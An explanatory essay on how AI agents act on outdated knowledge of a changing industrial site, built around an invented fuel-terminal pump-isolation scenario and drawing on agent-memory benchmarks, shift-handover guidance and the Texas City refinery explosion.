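# Keeping AI agents' knowledge of a changing worksite current: lessons from shift handover and permit-to-work failures

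## What it means for knowledge of a worksite to be out of date

Knowledge of a worksite goes out of date when the site changes and whoever is acting on that knowledge does not find out. Operators of refineries, fuel depots and chemical plants act on beliefs about current conditions, such as which pumps can start, which valves are shut and who is working where. A belief is stale if it was true when somebody recorded it but is no longer true. High-hazard industries have studied stale beliefs in human crews for decades, mostly through their rules for changing shifts and authorising dangerous work. AI researchers have more recently begun to measure the same fault in software that keeps notes about the world and acts on them later.

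In this invented example, an AI assistant at a fuel terminal answers operators' questions, drafts permits and raises maintenance work orders. The terminal receives petrol and diesel by pipeline, stores them in tanks and pumps them into road tankers. At 10 p.m. the assistant correctly notes that pump P-101 is isolated and tank 12 is filling. At 2 a.m. electricians who have fitted a new motor to P-101 restore its power to check that the shaft turns the right way, then leave it on. At 3:30 a.m. the night crew diverts the pipeline delivery from tank 12 to tank 14. Nobody tells the assistant about either change. At 7 a.m. a day-shift fitter asks it for a permit to open the pump casing and change a seal, and the draft includes the line "P-101: isolated". If the fitter trusts that line and starts work, the control room could start the pump while the fitter is working inside it.

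### The assistant and the site

The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight. The terminal's assistant has somewhat more oversight than that, since a person still signs the permit.

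A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Agent memory stores notes outside the window and brings them back in a later session. Document retrieval searches a larger collection, such as manuals, logs and old permits, and copies the passages that look relevant into the window. Many such systems judge relevance by similarity of meaning, which does not indicate whether a passage is still true. The ten o'clock note about P-101 therefore closely matches a question about P-101 at seven, even if the note is no longer true.

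None of this lets the assistant see the pump. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of agents' false beliefs, explains that an agent cannot observe the true state of its environment directly, so it maintains a "belief state" and works from that. Human operators are often in the same position, but they can go outside and check the pump.

In industry, a shift handover is the transfer of information and responsibility from an outgoing crew to an incoming one. *Shift handover*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also applies the term to transfers between shift and day workers, and between operations and maintenance in the middle of a shift. By that definition, a handover was needed when the electricians returned P-101 to the operators at two in the morning, although no shift had ended.

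A permit to work formally authorises a stated job, at a stated place and time, under stated precautions. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* describes permits as a means of communication between managers, supervisors, operators and the people doing the job, and warns that issuing one does not by itself make the job safe. A permit contains claims about the plant, which can go out of date like those in any other note.

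Isolation means separating equipment from its sources of energy or hazardous material, usually with locks and tags. *Isolation of plant*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, requires it wherever practicable before anyone inspects, repairs or cleans a machine. Under *Isolation procedures*, guidance from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, each worker should fit a personal lock or tag, and the site should test the isolation by trying to start the machine with everybody clear of it.

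The word "isolated" also covers conditions that differ greatly in how secure they are. *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, reproduces three grades for pipework. In a positive isolation, the crew separates the equipment completely, for instance by taking out a section of pipe. A proved isolation relies on closed valves, with a vent or bleed point through which the crew can confirm that the valves are holding. A non-proved isolation also relies on closed valves but gives the crew no way to check them before someone opens the system. If an assistant records only "P-101 isolated", a later reader can't tell whether the crew removed a section of pipe or only closed a valve that it couldn't check.

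### Four faults behind one wrong line

The line on the fitter's draft permit could be wrong for four different reasons, and nothing in its wording would show which.

In the story as told, the assistant's belief is stale. Sites plan for this sort of change. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a "test permit", which usually alters an isolation so that equipment can run, for example to check a motor's direction of rotation. No other work may go on under this permit. The electricians' test was legitimate, but they did not put the isolation back, and the assistant's note did not change. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give a parallel from consumer software. An agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends money and stores the result. Some sessions later, the number belongs to someone else, and the agent relies on its note and pays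 a stranger. They point out that the note is faithful to what the agent once observed, so the error is neither a hallucination nor a retrieval error.

Now suppose that nobody ever locked out the motor. The evening shift approved an isolation plan for P-101, and the assistant read the plan and recorded the isolation as done. That record was never true. It was as wrong at one minute past ten as it is at seven, so its age doesn't help to reveal the error, and a rule that notes expire after twelve hours would not have caught it.

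A third possibility is that the record is true and current but describes a different pump. P-102 stands beside P-101 and does the same duty. The electricians locked out P-102 and the log entry is correct, but the assistant attached it to P-101. Checking P-102's breaker again does not help, because the result is still correct and still irrelevant to P-101. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, build their test of agents around the requirement that facts be established about the right item. If an agent is to refund charge C2, reading an amount of $49.99 on charge C1 establishes nothing about C2, even if the two amounts match. In their single-action cases, an agent passes only if it establishes every required fact about the right item before taking exactly one correct action. The best of ten configurations passed 61.1% of the time. The failures also include agents that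 acted too early or not at all, so the score does not measure how common mix-ups between items are.

The last possibility, which is not a delivery problem, is that the agent receives a correct update but does not use it. Suppose the electrician did send a message at ten past two, "P-101 power restored", and the assistant's retrieval put it in the context window next to the older note, but the draft still says "isolated". *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the presence of a record in the context does not prove that the agent used it.

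The evidence that this happens is fairly strong. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two models the latest version of a fact, then replaced an unrelated statement with the fact's obsolete version, keeping the amount of text equal. Both models did worse, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a question is put matters a great deal. When a later message changed a fact about a user without saying so, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the old belief no longer held in 92% of cases if asked about it outright. When the question took the old belief for granted, the model resisted it in only 30%. The fitter's request is of the second kind, because people who ask for a permit to open a pump generally assume that the pump is isolated.

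In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted documentation stating that a certain command returned the complete solution to the task. In one test environment, agents saw the documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. The models might have avoided the command because it resembled cheating, which weakens this as evidence about how agents treat updates. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that whatever an agent has seen will affect what it does.

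In all four versions of the story, trying to start P-101, as SafeWork SA advises, would reveal that the motor was live, but not which version had happened. A terminal that only locked out the motor and corrected the permit might have the same fault the following week, because each cause needs a different fix. A shorter expiry time wouldn't prevent a confusion between two pumps, for example, and an agent that ignored one message could ignore a second.

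### How news of a change arrives

Stale beliefs differ in how much evidence of the change the agent received. Some changes are announced by a message, a new version of a document or a correction from a user. According to Ren and Zhang, most existing methods for maintaining agent memory depend on such announcements, an assumption they call "change announces itself". They note that the main alternative has been to check every record at every use, however much work that takes.

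Other changes can be inferred from news about something else. Chao and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the news bears on the same fact, as when a user who once lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities at a new flat in Portland, which suggests that their home has changed. In the second, the news bears on a different fact, and the assistant has to work out the consequence, as when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. At the terminal, a log entry giving P-101's vibration at full speed is an example of the first form, because an isolated pump does not turn. An entry saying that loading bay 3 is filling tankers again is an example of the second, because only a reader who knows that no other pump feeds bay 3 can infer from it that P-101 has power.

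Across both forms and three styles of question, the best off-the-shelf model that Chao and colleagues tested, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. On direct questions, it scored 92% for changes to the same fact but 69% for consequences it had to trace. These scenarios came from everyday life, where common sense is enough to connect a change to its consequences. At a fuel terminal, that connection is more likely to be in a piping drawing that the assistant has never retrieved, so the task is probably harder there.

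A silent change sends the agent no message or signal, as when electricians restore the power, write nothing down and go home. Whether a change is silent depends on the observer, since the electricians know what they did. More changes are silent to someone who works far from the equipment. HSE's *Why are good communications important?* cites research on plants that moved control to a central room, where communication often suffered and operators could lose their hands-on overview of the real plant. An AI assistant never had that overview, because it receives only text and whatever instrument readings somebody has connected to it.

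An agent can miss a silent change even when it could easily look it up. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked a search-equipped agent whether a museum in Normandy was open, and it found that the museum was closed until October 2027. When asked instead for a Normandy itinerary, the same agent included the museum without checking. The main experiment used the deaths of public figures. At high reasoning effort, nearly all configurations were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether the person was alive. When the request was for, say, veteran computer scientists to write a foreword, accuracy with the models' own search tools fell by a median of 27.5 points because agents kept recommending people who had died. Similarly, the assistant at the terminal may be able to look up the state of P-101's breaker in a database within a second, but nothing in the fitter's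 request prompts it to do so. How long it can safely go without checking depends on how quickly that kind of fact changes.

### Why worksites are hard

Most of the agent research concerns one user's affairs or a single set of accounts, but on a worksite several parties alter the same equipment. *Fabrication site construction safety recommended practice* (2018), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, recommends a separate lock for each job when two or more jobs need isolation at the same point. If the seal on P-101 and a flow meter downstream both depend on one closed valve, the fitter can finish the seal, remove a lock and truthfully report the job complete while the valve must stay shut for the meter. An assistant that follows only the fitter's work order would have an accurate record of the job but be wrong about whether the valve can be opened. HSE therefore advises sites to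 link related permits and display them so that staff can check which equipment is isolated or under maintenance.

Abnormal states such as isolation are also meant to be temporary. A user's home town may stay the same for years, but the IChemE Safety Centre gives the example of a permit for high-risk jobs that is valid for at most twelve hours or until the shift ends. The isolation under that permit may change for a test in the meantime. The facts that matter most to the fitter's safety are therefore among the quickest to go out of date.

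Some actions cannot be undone. In 1983 the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England accidentally discharged highly radioactive waste liquor into the sea, which HSE attributes to a failure of communication between shifts. HSE also lists failures in isolating plant and returning it to service among the main causes of loss-of-containment incidents, in which a hazardous substance escapes from the equipment meant to hold it.

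Ren and Zhang measured the difference between a stale answer and a stale action in simulated phone, payment and music applications, using a mid-sized open model. After silent changes to the data, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts at action tasks, for example by paying the wrong person. The same model with no memory did so once. But the agent with memory completed more of those tasks, 43.3% compared with 37.1%, because its notes still helped where the facts had not changed. A terminal manager who compared the two only by jobs completed would therefore have preferred the agent with memory, despite its wrong-target actions.

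## How AI agents come to act on outdated information

The fuel terminal assistant's software puts documents, old notes, earlier tool results and the user's request into one context window, and the model uses all of them to write its answer. An outdated fact in any of these can end up in the answer. An agent can also make mistakes by failing to consider how long ago it learned something or what else a change has affected.

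### Outdated documents

Suppose the terminal's isolation procedure for P-101 names a single breaker, which was correct for the old motor. The new motor has a small heater that keeps damp out while the pump is idle, and the heater runs from a separate circuit. When the fitter asks how to isolate the pump, the search finds the procedure because it is about isolating P-101, and the model turns it into a short answer. The procedure may have a revision date that predates the new motor. An attentive reader of the procedure could notice that date, but the model's answer may well leave it out.

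In March 2026 Amazon said that an incident in its online shop involved an engineer following "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal ...". The company was rebutting reporting by the Financial Times, and the two accounts differ on much else.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. According to the newspaper, an internal document for a meeting on 10 March originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the newspaper also quoted Amazon as describing a "high blast radius", meaning that the failures spread widely. According to Tom's Hardware,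 a senior vice president told staff that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before deployment.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code and that it had introduced no new approval requirements. It blamed even the wiki incident on a user error whose effects its own systems allowed to spread too far. Amazon did not say in its statement which outage this was, and it may not have been the six-hour one, which the company attributed to a faulty code deployment.

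The wiki incident is not in dispute, since Amazon reported it. The word "inferred" suggests that the wiki did not state the advice explicitly. If so, the engineer was reading a newly written recommendation, without any signs of age the old page might have shown. Roytburg quotes an earlier wording in which "an agent" drew the inference, where Amazon's page now has "an AI tool". In both versions a person carried out the advice, as the fitter at the terminal would. Amazon gives no details of the page or the advice, so the case is good evidence that this happens but does not show how often.

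### Memory search that ignores which version is current

Agent memory software usually finds notes by similarity. It converts each note and each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. "P-101 isolated" and "P-101 power restored" are both about the state of P-101, so a question about its state matches them about equally well, and the calculation does not favour the later note.

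*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search retrieves outdated information from memory, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The memory held every version of each fact, and the question asked for the current one. Across 468 facts, the search returned an outdated version first 53% of the time.

Sorting the closest matches by date, newest first, raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46% to 93%. But a model usually reads several results, and the outdated version was still among them. When Murshed passed the top five results to two models, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33% after the change, while GLM-4.6's rose only from 61% to 68%.

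To test whether the leftover versions caused the wrong answers, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first result for every question. One kept the outdated statements further down the list, while the other had overwritten them. Qwen2.5 answered 33% of the questions correctly when the outdated statements were kept and 98% when they were overwritten, and GLM-4.6 answered 68% and 98%. Only the results below the first can explain the difference.

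*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* gives similar evidence from a simpler search that matches words. The accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), even though the text always included the newest version of the fact. In the equal-length comparison described earlier, replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version cut the same model's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3 14B, a larger and newer model, fell only to 87.8%.

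That experiment probably overstates the problem for a plant. Its "new" facts were invented, such as Thomas Kyd being the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete ones often matched what the models had learned in training. That training may partly explain why the models tended to give the old answer, but it would not have the same effect in a plant, because no model has learned in training that P-101 is isolated. Murshed's result is less open to this objection because the changes were real and Qwen2.5 could answer only 9% of the questions without notes.

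The simplest fix in Murshed's study was to show the model the year of each statement. With the years visible, the memory that kept every statement did almost as well as the one that overwrote old ones, scoring 98% with Qwen2.5 and 96% with GLM-4.6. A terminal could do the same by printing a time next to every note it gives the assistant.

A wrong date, however, can lead an agent to trust outdated information. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar entry for a meeting in Room B, and a stale note placing the meeting in Room A. The larger models ignored the note when it was plainly older. When the note was dated later than the calendar entry, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the smallest. A date one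 day later was enough to cause the increase. The false date seems to have misled the larger models because they could read the dates correctly. Labelling the text as a stored note removed the increase.

These models are tiny by current standards, but a plant could easily produce such a false date. Suppose the assistant writes a summary of the night at 06:00 and includes "P-101 isolated" from its 22:00 note. If the software stamps the whole summary "06:00", the old isolation will look newer than an electrician's 02:10 message that the power is back on. The summary needs to show when somebody last observed each fact, as well as when the summary was written.

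Software can also miss an update because it doesn't recognise that the new note is about the same thing as the old one, since people rarely repeat a full name. Murshed tested this by shortening the names in later statements, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". A memory that overwrote notes only when the full name matched had returned the current version first for 97% of questions, but this fell to 17% when all the later statements used short names. Operators who write "P-101" in one entry and "the seal pump" in the next would cause the same problem. An assistant that matched names more loosely might find more of the updates, but on a site where P-101 stands beside P-102, it could also overwrite the wrong pump's note.

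A memory product's advertised method for handling updates may not work as installed, either. Murshed tested Graphiti, which marks old facts as invalid when new ones arrive but whose default search ignores the marks. Graphiti returned the current version first for 35% of questions as installed and for 83% once the search used the marks. Between two releases, another product, Mem0, lost its step for reconciling new facts with old ones. ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, has a model edit related notes whenever a new one arrives. With Qwen2.5 as the model, it deleted so many notes that the search returned no version, current or outdated, for 13% of the facts. It did much better with GLM-4.6.

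In Murshed's main tests, the facts had yearly dates and arrived in order, so the newest statement was always the current one. Entries in plant logs can arrive out of order. An operator who reads a gauge at midnight may not type the reading in until three, after someone else has logged a later one.

### An early observation kept through a long task

An agent can act on a stale fact without having any long-term memory. Suppose the assistant starts preparing the morning's permits at 1:45 a.m. As its first step it reads the breaker database, which correctly shows P-101 locked out. It then works through drawings and job cards for the rest of the list and reaches P-101's permit at 2:30, half an hour after the electricians restored the power. The database result from 1:45 is still in the context window, word for word, and the model copies it into the draft. (On longer tasks the software may also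 condense earlier steps to save space, which can lose details.)

The agent's own actions can also make its first reading outdated. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called TicToc, in which some conversations begin with a tool reporting how many places or slots are available. The user then has the agent book them one by one, and eventually asks for one too many. The original figure is still in the conversation, but to answer correctly the agent has to subtract the bookings it has made since or query the tool again.

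*Words to World* (2026) describes a related weakness in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent works. Agents built on the coding tools Codex and Claude Code often scheduled the right kind of action but failed to get the device into the required state by a later checkpoint. Some of these failures probably came from scheduling errors rather than outdated beliefs. Either way, an agent that assumed its action had worked would then hold a false belief about the device.

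### No account of elapsed time

In the text a model reads, the next message follows the last one whether three seconds or eight hours have passed. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting fault "temporal blindness". A person returning to a control room after eight hours would expect things to have changed, but an agent without timestamps can't detect the gap. It can also err in the other direction, looking up a fixed fact again because it can't detect that it checked a moment ago.

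The TicToc test covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which change slowly, to intensive-care monitors and train delays. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Cheng and colleagues made three versions of each conversation, identical except for the gap before the last question. The gaps were about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing subjects, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing ones. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed on whether the agent should check again.

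The score is the average of how often the agent checked when people thought it should and how often it didn't check when they thought it didn't need to. An agent that always checked or never checked would score 50%, because it would get 100% on one measure and 0% on the other. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with a timestamp on every message.

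Most of the models used the timestamps badly. They called tools more often overall, including when people thought a fresh check unnecessary. Stating the gap, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four points for a few models and nothing for most. Models also checked more in longer conversations, however much time had passed, which suggests that they were using the number of messages as a rough measure of how old their information was. At the terminal, that measure would fail on a quiet night, when the assistant might receive three messages in eight hours while conditions at the plant changed.

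Cheng and colleagues found that the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Earlier work had shown that models can do well on explicit questions about time, so the models in TicToc may have been able to reason about time but not done so. A general reminder that the environment may change and that time has passed made little or no difference. Worked examples of when to check substantially helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most of the others. Further training on TicToc's examples greatly improved five small open models, even on scenarios they had not seen. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds elapsed time to the model as a separate numerical input, outside the visible text, but tests this without a full agent.

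The models tested in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The test is also an imperfect guide for plants because its standard is ordinary people's sense of how fast things change. That sense is probably sound for train delays, but for P-101 the age of the note matters less than what has happened to the job, because an isolation can stay in place for a week and then end within minutes of the electricians finishing.

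### Requests that take the old state for granted

STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, includes requests that assume an old state still holds, like the fitter's, alongside two other kinds of question. It contains 400 scenarios with three questions each. In every scenario, the user later says something that implies an earlier fact about them is no longer true, without stating the change.

A language model wrote pairs of statements for the scenarios, and a second model rejected pairs whose contradiction was too obvious. Human experts then reviewed and edited the rest. Chao and colleagues put the two statements in each pair into separate conversations and placed them among unrelated chats, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Another model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time.

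For the user who cycled to work and then broke a leg, the three questions would be as follows.

- The direct question asks whether the user still commutes by bicycle.
- The presupposing request takes the old fact as given: since the user cycles every day, please write a maintenance plan for the bike.
- The open request mentions neither fact and asks for a commuting plan for the week.

At the terminal, the direct question would be "Is P-101 still isolated?" and the open request might be "Plan this morning's maintenance."

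The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Same fact" covers changes like the move to Portland, and "knock-on" covers those like the broken leg, where the system has to work out the consequence. The first nine rows are models that read the history directly, and the next five are memory products running on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Overall | Direct: same fact | Direct: knock-on | Presupposing: same fact | Presupposing: knock-on | Open: same fact | Open: knock-on |
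|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.8 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
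| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.6 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| LiCoMemory | 7.6 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| A-mem | 5.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
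| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Nearly every system did badly on requests that assumed an outdated fact was still true. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, no plain model got more than 5% of them right. Qwen3.5 27B recognised 76% of same-fact changes when asked directly, but got only 4% right when the request assumed the old state. This may be because such a request restates the old fact and is the newest text in the context window.

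Search failures explain only part of this. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the five memory products, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the direct questions and presupposing requests. Yet when it retrieved the newer statement for a presupposing request, its answer was still wrong 99% of the time. LightMem could also have updated the old statement earlier. When the newer statement arrived, the old one was among the three most closely related notes 60.5% of the time, but the software flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for updating.

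STALE tests only everyday conversation and gives the system nothing to consult except the history, whereas an assistant at a terminal might be able to query a breaker database. Its scores therefore show how these systems handle conflicting text, but they can't be read as error rates for an industrial assistant.

The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and some later evidence suggests the gap between recognising a conflict and acting on it has persisted. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on memories containing conflicts that the record could not settle. The models were better at noticing and diagnosing a conflict than at expressing appropriate uncertainty or asking the question that would resolve it. For the fitter, an assistant that mentioned conflicting records about P-101 but still issued the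 draft would be only slightly safer than one that missed the conflict.

### One change that should cancel another fact

Suppose that at half past three the night crew diverts the pipeline delivery from tank 12 to tank 14, and the operator logs this as "valve 7 shut, valve 9 open". The assistant has an older note that tank 14 is free for hand sampling. Sampling there is now dangerous, because static electricity can ignite the vapour in a tank while fuel is flowing in. A search for "tank 14 sampling" may miss the new log entry, since it mentions neither the tank nor sampling. Even if the assistant retrieved the entry, it would still need a record of which tank valve 9 feeds.

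STALE's knock-on scenarios have this structure, and nearly every system did worse on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 55% on open requests and from 30% to 14% on presupposing ones. Chao and colleagues also measured how strongly parts of the text influenced one another inside two Qwen3.5 models. The link between the older and newer conversations was weak, and the links from the question to each of them were stronger. This suggests that the models did not reconcile the two statements before the question arrived. The samples were small and the measurements don't establish a cause, but if the pattern is general, an agent won't have connected valve 9 to the sampling note before somebody asks about tank 14.

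A separate benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, gives a model a long list of numbered facts in which later entries replace earlier ones. Some questions need one fact, and others need a chain of several. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects the published scores. With a list of about 6,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 92% of the single-fact questions but only 28% of the chained ones. At 262,000 tokens, its scores were 60% and 5%, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 78% and 28%. The benchmark's own runs limited answers to ten tokens, which left GPT-4o no room to write out intermediate steps, so part of the drop on chained questions may come from that limit.

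CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built, updates its notes when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It extracts possible changes from the new conversation, then looks for old notes they might affect, including notes in other categories. A change of address, for example, prompts it to check notes on commuting habits. A language model classifies each old note as still valid, stale, needing replacement or uncertain. When answering later questions, the system uses the notes still marked as active, treats stale ones as history, and does not fall back on the old value where a fact has become uncertain.

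Running on GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the history directly. On presupposing requests, the score rose from zero to 78% for same-fact changes and 75% for knock-on ones. The "uncertain" status would be particularly useful at a plant. If the electricians close their job card without recording how they left the breaker, the assistant could change P-101 from "isolated" to "unknown", and a permit request would then lead to a check. But CUPMem relies on a fixed list of categories suited to personal life. A version for the terminal would need a list that reflected which valves feed which tanks, and somebody would have to keep that list up to date as well.

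CUPMem was much weaker on open requests, with 32% and 43%. Sun and He (2026) offer an explanation in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. The usual way to check a draft answer is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence. But an answer to an open request can depend on a stale belief without stating it, as when an assistant suggests weekend outings around Seattle to someone who has moved to Austin. In their tests, such checkers caught 44% to 100% of the stale assumptions behind direct questions and presupposing requests, but only 6% to 38% of those behind open requests.

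Their own system also works from the changed facts to the draft, listing each fact that has changed and checking whether the draft is consistent with its current value. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. Both versions run several extra checking steps for every question, so neither score measures Claude Sonnet 5 alone. A variant scored 87.9%, but only by seeing all three of a scenario's questions together, which would not happen in normal use.

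Starting from recent changes can reveal outdated assumptions that aren't written in a plan. Suppose a morning work plan begins with replacing the seal on pump P-101. The plan depends on the pump being isolated, even if the word "isolated" appears nowhere in it. A checker that examined only the written claims could pass the plan even though power was restored to P-101 at 2 a.m. Starting from that change would give the checker a reason to look at every job on the pump.

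## What a handover has to pass on

A checker that works from the night's changes depends on someone having written them down, and plant crews do much of this writing around a handover. Britain's HSE divides an effective handover into three stages: the outgoing person prepares, the two people exchange the information the work requires, and the incoming person cross-checks it while taking over responsibility.

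Each stage was a chance to notice that the motor on P-101 was live. While preparing to return the pump, the electricians could have checked the breaker against their job card and noticed that they hadn't put the isolation back. During the exchange, they could have told the night operator that the power was on. The operator could also have looked at the breaker before accepting the pump.

HSE wants the exchange to happen face to face, in speech and in writing, with both people responsible for its success. Wilkinson and Lardner (2012), in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, argue that companies concentrate on this middle stage and neglect the other two. They say preparation begins at the start of the shift. An operator who waits until ten to six to start writing has to rely on memory for what happened at midnight.

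*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) reports on 15 handovers observed at a large British refinery. All were face to face and lasted one to eleven minutes. In a fifth of them, the researchers saw no sign that the outgoing operator had prepared. Only one incoming operator took notes, but all of them read back through the earlier logs afterwards. The researchers found no evidence of any misunderstanding, so a site can run imperfect handovers for a long time without seeing any harm from them.

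Most of the refinery's logs were blank ruled diaries that mainly recorded what had already happened, with little about what should or might happen next. The refinery then gave every log five compulsory headings: safety, maintenance and technical problems, work outstanding, comments, and the authors' signatures. "Work outstanding" would have been the natural place for the electricians to write that P-101 still had power.

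### Handovers that need more care

HSE tells companies to identify their higher-risk handovers. Wilkinson and Lardner adapt this list from its guidance:

- handovers after a long absence, such as a crew change or a long rest period;
- handovers between experienced and inexperienced staff;
- handovers during a plant or process upset;
- handovers in the middle of a maintenance job;
- handovers while a safety system is overridden or unavailable.

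Adamson and colleagues suggest that handovers are harder when the two operators understand the plant differently, because the listener can misunderstand what is said without either of them noticing. Two operators who have run the same stable plant for several days share most of their understanding of it, so a few words may be enough.

When an AI agent starts a new session, all it knows about the plant comes from its general training and the text its software supplies. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. By Adamson and colleagues' reasoning, every new session is a higher-risk handover, because the agent resembles both a worker returning from a long absence and an inexperienced colleague.

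The work on P-101 also fits another item on the list, because the pump is still under maintenance when the day shift arrives. According to HSE, most of the accidents that followed a communication failure at handover involved planned maintenance. HSE advises sites to finish such work within one shift if they can.

### The log at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Crews were restarting a unit whose 170-foot tower processed raffinate, a liquid hydrocarbon mixture. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes how little the day shift knew about what the night shift had done.

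The night lead operator filled the tower and its connected equipment from a small control room near the unit. He then stopped the start-up and left the tower's liquid outlet valve closed. He had not marked off the completed steps in the written procedure, which in any case assumed one continuous start-up. Shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour before his shift ended, he briefly described his work to his supervisor and the operator in the central control room, then went home. The entry in the central logbook read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, and "pack" meant fill.

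The day operator took over the central control room shortly after six. The night operator he relieved had not filled the tower and could add little to the log. The day operator took the log entry to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the heat exchangers and piping were also full. The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. The day operator and supervisor most needed to hear from the person who had filled the tower, but that person had left before either of them arrived.

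The entry leaves out the quantity, which equipment was full, how far the crew had got in the procedure, the position of the outlet valve and what the next crew should do. A high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., and a second alarm that should have sounded had failed. Nobody had noticed the failure, so it could not have been handed over unless one of the crews had checked the equipment.

The day crew also missed a decision made outside the control room. At a meeting that morning, a second supervisor, who had no experience of the unit, heard that the start-up could not go ahead because the receiving tanks were thought to be full. Nobody passed this on to the unit's operators, and the first supervisor told them to start. A handover record therefore needs to list work that must not begin as well as work that remains to be done.

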